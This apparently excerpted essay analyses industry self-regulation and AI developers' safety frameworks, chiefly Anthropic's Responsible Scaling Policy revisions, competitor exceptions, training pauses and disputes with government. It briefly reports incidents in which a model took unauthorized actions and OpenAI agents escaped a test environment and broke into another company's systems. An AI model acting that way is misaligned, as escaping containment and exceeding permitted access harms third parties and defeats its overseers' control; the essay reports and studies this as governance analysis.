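| Who could punish a company | Newspapers, recruits, unions and customers | Mostly other members, through embarrassment | Regulator, insurer and other utilities |
| What they could observe | Large job cuts | Membership and reported emissions, but little about how well a company followed the codes | Grades based on inspections |
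| What happened | The penalty weakened as more companies cut jobs | Members improved no faster than nonmembers | No utility left, and operations became more reliable |

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King later described three features that effective programs share. They use the threat of government regulation or the power of outside organizations to discipline members, they evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and they give members a place to negotiate new rules as conditions change. INPO fits this description fairly well, although its inspectors came largely from the industry and it kept its grades from the public. Early Responsible Care held many meetings but had no independent evaluation or credible penalty.

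The number of companies matters too. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry, which tempts each company to rely on the others' efforts. Suppose a precaution costs a company $3 million and saves its industry $100 million in expected damage to its reputation, shared equally. In an industry of 26 companies, the company's own share is about $3.8 million, so it should take the precaution even if there is no penalty for not doing so. In an industry of 1,500 companies, roughly the number in King and Lenox's data, its share is less than $70,000. In reality the shares are unequal, and King and Lenox found that large and well-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care.

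Nuclear utilities also faced less competition than chemical companies, so they had less reason to fear that spending more on safety would lose them customers to a careless rival. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* mentions further obstacles to copying INPO in the oil industry, which has many more companies, more varied technology and more trade secrets to protect from inspectors who work for competitors.

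Voluntary programs seem riskiest when they replace regulation instead of adding to it. *Changing Business as Usual* gives two examples. In 2004, American regulators let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The regulators' chairman ended it during the financial crisis in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed." Electric utilities avoided federal rules on coal ash by adopting a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. These examples were selected as failures, so they don't show how often such programs fail, but in both cases nobody outside the industry was responsible for noticing that the precautions were inadequate.

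### Inertia on both sides

Structural inertia can protect a costly norm when an organization has built other systems around it. Japanese companies hired new graduates each year and based pay and promotion largely on age. A company that stopped hiring to save money left a gap in its hierarchy that would last for decades. Companies that tried a hiring freeze during the 1970s oil crisis soon abandoned it because it cost more than they had expected. A safety norm could have similar protection. If a hospital's software will not schedule an operation until someone has recorded a second check, dropping the check means changing the software too.

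The same inertia can delay a norm that an organization needs. In 2000, BP had three serious accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland, and investigators found weaknesses in how it managed safety. Five years later, an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. American investigators concluded that BP had not made the changes needed after Grangemouth. BP had also considered removing the outdated equipment involved in the explosion but kept it, partly because of the cost.

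Cost-cutting explains much of this, but BP's existing safety norm may have made matters worse. Managers measured and rewarded personal safety, which meant preventing injuries such as slips and sprains, and paid less attention to the equipment and procedural failures that cause explosions. The company later reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. Figures like these could convince managers that they already took safety seriously. *Social Movements and the Dynamics of Institutions and Organizations* describes a more political obstacle, in which people who gain power from existing arrangements use it to block alternatives. A safety department that built its reputation on preventing falls may not welcome criticism of what it measures.

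Inertia can also make a norm hard to restore after it collapses. Ahmadjian and Robinson found that a Japanese company that had cut jobs once was more likely to do so again. Some companies had begun telling new recruits not to expect a job for life, and those recruits would have less reason to be loyal. Ahmadjian and Robinson therefore predicted that permanent employment, which companies had introduced because workers were scarce, would not return in its old form even when Japan's aging population made workers scarce again.

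## AI safety commitments under competition and state pressure

When AI developers began publishing frontier safety frameworks, no insurer offered a discount for following one, and no regulator could force a company to keep its commitments. The norm of following them therefore depended largely on the example of the leading companies, several of which had stated in advance what might lead them to relax it.

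### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards." OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions.

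Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had included a clause of this kind from the start.

| Date | Developer | What could justify weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | An "extreme emergency," such as a "clearly bad actor" about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
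| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" |

Anthropic's first clause allowed it to loosen its safeguards only in a desperate situation, but by April 2025 all three companies' policies could allow this in response to ordinary carelessness by a competitor. The companies may have copied one another, but they also faced the same problem. If anyone can get help with a biological weapon from a competitor's model, a company that blocks such requests loses customers and prevents little harm.

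However, the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. A third developer could then point to two competitors with weak safeguards instead of one. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each reduction may look harmless once other developers have weakened their safeguards.

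### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's original policy implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptably low. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced it with a version that no longer implies this.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that Anthropic cannot reduce enough | Implied promise to pause | Promise to delay only in two situations involving competitors |
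| Protecting model weights from theft by states | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Specified for two levels beyond current capabilities | Specified for one level |
| First threshold for automated AI research | A model can do the job of an entry-level researcher | A model can double the pace of AI progress |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required |
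| Reports on overall risk | No regular requirement | Every three to six months |
| Safety goals | Broad standards for later models | A public roadmap of specific but nonbinding goals |

The new policy also requires an outside review when a report covers the most capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The policy no longer includes radiological and nuclear risks.

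Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delaying development if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all competitors with similarly capable models can show that they have contained the risk. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's default has changed. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless, but it now starts with weaker ones and raises them if competitors are careful. The difference is large when nobody knows exactly what competitors are doing. Suppose there are five competitors, and each has a 10% chance of being visibly careless, a 40% chance of being visibly careful and a 50% chance of being hard to judge. Under the old rule, Anthropic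 could justify weakening its safeguards only if it saw a careless competitor, so the stronger safeguards would be secure 59% of the time. Under the new rule, without a clear lead, it would have to adopt them only if all five were visibly careful, which would happen 1% of the time.

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger to society depends on all developers. If one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. This was a prediction about competition, and Anthropic acknowledged in the same passage that the situation had not yet arisen.

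Anthropic also reviewed its hope for a race to the top. It counted three successes: the policy had pushed its staff to develop better safeguards, other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and governments had begun to require them. However, its thresholds had not produced the agreement about danger that it wanted. A large laboratory trial on biological risk gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished. Federal action on safety had been slow, and Anthropic might eventually need some protections that no single company could provide. The research organization RAND had described its own highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible."

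These failures help explain the timing. A conditional promise is easy to keep while its condition is far off. In 2023, Anthropic could promise to stop at dangerous capabilities because its models were nowhere near most of them. The promise became harder to keep as the models improved, and Anthropic revised it before it had to follow the strictest parts. The fact that the original promise lasted more than two years is therefore weak evidence that it was durable.

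### Whether an unkeepable promise is worse

Williams and Freund at first disliked the revision but came to see it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had three options if it couldn't make a model safe enough:

- It could pause and fall behind.
- It could keep the promise on paper and use the exception for careless competitors, which would give it a reason to argue that its own model added little risk.
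- It could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the risks.

They preferred the last option. They also pointed out that the old policy discouraged honesty about capabilities, since admitting that a model had reached a threshold could force the company to stop.

This is a good defense of admitting that a promise is unrealistic, but it does not show that Anthropic had to give up so much. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have committed to minimum spending on its safety goals or required the board to approve the most capable models. An outside body could also have decided whether competitors were careless enough to justify an exception, which would have addressed the incentive to make excuses without removing the promise.

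Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the revision to justify weakening their own commitments without publishing more in return. Many of these companies had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so a retreat could spread the same way. It could also make later retreats less embarrassing, as happened with job cuts in Japan. As a baseline, METR counted eight of twelve frameworks with conditions for halting development in December 2025. If several companies have since removed those conditions without adding anything like Anthropic's risk reports, the worry was justified.

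### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic partly restored the idea of a pause in later versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to stop development whenever it thought this appropriate. In the July version, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. Neither statement commits the company to anything, but it later paused twice.

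In the first pause, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic was the second leading developer to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI.

The second came after Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which the company explained that it had based this decision on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest model probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Under the new policy, meeting the threshold required more security research, monitoring and reporting,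 but not a pause.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and alignment had not improved enough. (A model is aligned if it behaves as its developers and users intend.) *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) distinguishes this delay from a separate decision to hold back the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic had better tools for detecting misuse. The company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, having already moved dozens.

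Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

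The two pauses suggest that dropping the promise did not end the practice, but the promise may still have been necessary, because a binding commitment matters most when a company would rather not pause. Anthropic chose how long to wait, and nobody outside the company could require it to wait longer.

Several pressures could explain the November delay. Amodei said that no incident had caused it. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that prominent safety researchers had recently broken with Anthropic, and that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day the company went public. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that voters had just shown their dislike of AI in the midterm elections and that House Democrats had made regulating it a priority. Because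 these events came within a few months of each other, we cannot tell from the timing whether Anthropic was responding to the risk, its critics or the prospect of new laws.

Amodei wants all developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying this alone for 14 days. The difference supports its claim that it can do more if others do the same.

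### Why competitors might follow

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains more specifically how the race to the top works. When someone turns down other companies and joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell those companies why. Amodei writes that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

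This combines competition for staff with normative pressure, and it resembles the case of the Japanese companies that were popular with graduates and held out longer against job cuts. It should work as long as sought-after researchers are scarce and care about safety. If recruits come mainly for money, as Amodei has reportedly feared, the pressure will weaken. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also warns that candidates might praise a practice to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, which could give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much it matters.

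Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic is encouraging two races at once. By building very capable models, it gives competitors a reason to build them faster, and this could do more harm than its example does good. Amodei admits there is a tension, because the leading company has the most influence over others but also speeds up the field.

Competitors' response to the waiting period should help test Amodei's account. The account will look stronger if they adopt one in the next few months without a law requiring it, especially if they are losing candidates to Anthropic. The early signs are mixed. OpenAI has also expressed support for pacing development, but according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models the day before Amodei's announcement.

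### How well developers keep their promises

A norm can also weaken if companies leave it in place but stop following it. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments the companies had made to the Biden White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

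These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it would get zero, so the study may understate compliance. But outsiders who cannot check a promise have little reason to reward the companies that keep it. Early Responsible Care had the same weakness.

Disclosure may have worsened. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers publish, gave developers an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the questions and the set of companies, so part of the drop may not reflect changes in behavior. Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The Future of Life Institute's governance grades also varied a lot. If legitimacy required a company to perform well on these measures, we would expect fewer companies near the bottom.

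In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had violated its own policy by finishing one set of tests three days late and leaving some basic techniques out of others. It judged the danger to be minimal, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The extension may have been sensible, since Anthropic said the short deadline had led to rushed work, but it also meant that the same delay would no longer count as a violation.

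The risk reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026 have given outsiders more to examine. Its first report concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version in response.

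In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. The review is a more useful check than a company's assessment of itself, because METR saw private information and could disagree in public.

However, Anthropic could remove confidential information from what METR published. In a related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removal means readers have to trust METR on the points that matter most.

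Anthropic has met some of its new goals early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards, nearly three months ahead of schedule. But the company chose the goal, set the date and judged the result. It can also change its goals, although it has promised to try not to weaken them just because it can't meet them.

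### State pressure in both directions

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes it harder for a large developer to abandon its framework altogether, but it does less to protect the particular promises in that framework. Anthropic still rewrote its main policy in February.

Federal politicians have also tried to remove state rules. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the moratorium out. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

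In the November essay, Amodei argued that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The essay proposes five elements for such a law:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of new models.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit them.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
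- A speed limit would restrict how fast AI could improve itself.
- Developers could not continue past certain capabilities unless safety had improved as well.

According to Johnson, Anthropic already has outside evaluators working inside the company, including some from METR. A law requiring this would impose on competitors a practice Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. It would solve the collective action problem Anthropic described in February, but it would also suit Anthropic commercially.

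If Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, companies' responses would help show why they had published frameworks. Those that did so only to comply would probably make theirs vaguer or stop updating them, while those responding to staff or customers would probably change little.

Governments can also press a company to loosen its limits on how its AI is used, as the Defense Department did with Anthropic. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, but would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, the department demanded permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which can prevent military contractors from using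 a supplier's products in their work for the department.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours and said the agreement included similar limits. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Anthropic and the government still cooperated after the dispute began. The company signed the White House accord in September and consulted officials about its cryptography findings in December.

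I doubt that Anthropic's policy revision was a concession, although it took effect during this dispute. The revision concerned catastrophic risks rather than military uses, and Anthropic kept the two limits that the department wanted removed.

DiMaggio and Powell would expect a company to give in more readily if it depended heavily on the department. The contract's maximum value was about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the company could afford to lose it. The threat to its other business was more serious, because contractors and cloud providers also work for the military. A smaller developer with mostly military customers would probably have found it harder to refuse.

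### Normalization of deviance

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that safety norms can also weaken without anyone deciding to abandon them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed this idea in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen erosion in the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe.

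Barkett and colleagues identify four causes in the Challenger disaster, the accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners:

- Pressure to produce results makes caution look like an obstacle.
- Past success makes people too confident.
- The division of labor keeps warnings from those who could act on them.
- Outside overseers become too close to the organizations they oversee.

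They see all four in AI development. Developers compete intensely, treat uneventful releases as evidence of safety, separate safety teams from product teams, and write and enforce most of their own rules.

They call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. I think this goes too far, because an uneventful release is evidence of safety, though weak. Suppose each of a developer's releases has the same chance of causing a catastrophe, and that chance is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. After ten releases without a catastrophe, the probability that the chance is 1% rises only from 50% to 60%. This estimate applies to the next model only if it is as dangerous as the earlier ones, and a more capable model may well be more dangerous.

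A larger weakness is that Barkett and colleagues chose three organizations that had disasters. Many organizations under the same pressures may never have one, and we would need to study them too before concluding that the four causes predict disaster. Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof" and that their cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure.

Their article also cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed temporary pauses in training that summer. Developers who had fully normalized such warnings would probably have carried on as before, so the pauses look more like learning, although developers could still ignore less dramatic warnings.

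Barkett and colleagues propose a useful test of whether companies are learning or normalizing deviance. If they are learning, they should change their policies after new evidence about safety, and qualify or strengthen their thresholds. If they are normalizing deviance, the changes should follow competitive events, and exceptions for competitors should become more entrenched. Anthropic's published revisions allow a rough first attempt at this test.

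| Revision | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Broader exception for careless competitors; tests every six months instead of three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | | New threshold for helping state weapons programs |
| May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer kinds of insider | |
| February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; strongest security only a recommendation | Regular risk reports, public goals, some outside review |
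| April 2026 | | The trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| By July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance | Anthropic discloses each redaction in the public version |

The provisions about competitors fit normalization, since they began as an exception for emergencies, became broader in 2024, and were central to the policy by 2026. It is also worrying that Anthropic narrowed a security standard in May 2025, the same month it began applying it. But the policy also came to require more disclosure and outside review, which fits learning better. Overall, Anthropic's commitments have shifted from what it will do toward what it will report.

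One company's revisions cannot settle the question, and another reader might classify them differently. A better study would cover all twelve frameworks and have people classify each change without knowing its date or what competitors were doing at the time.

### Whether careful companies lose ground

Developers plainly feel competitive pressure. Anthropic cited it as the reason for the most important revision to its framework, and OpenAI and DeepMind allowed for it in theirs. It is much less clear that any developer has fallen behind competitors because it was careful.

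Anthropic's history does not fit the theory easily. The company followed its original policy, which implied a promise to pause, from September 2023 to February 2026. Three months later it was valued at $965 billion, more than OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's most recent valuation, from March, was $852 billion, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026).

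This doesn't prove that caution has no commercial cost. The promise never forced Anthropic to stop, and the company described the cost of the safeguards it did adopt as reasonable. It might have grown faster without them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but the company could have made those sacrifices and still overtaken OpenAI because of its business customers.

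Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the November delay was announced, so investors did not seem to mind it. But the delay may have had little to do with the rise, because rumors had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. A single day's share price also doesn't show what customers will do, only what investors expect.

Anthropic's decision to hold back new models should provide better evidence. If business customers move to competitors during the delay and do not return, caution will have measurably reduced Anthropic's business. Comparing customers who needed the delayed models with those satisfied with the existing ones would show this most clearly, because general changes in Anthropic's reputation or prices should affect both groups.
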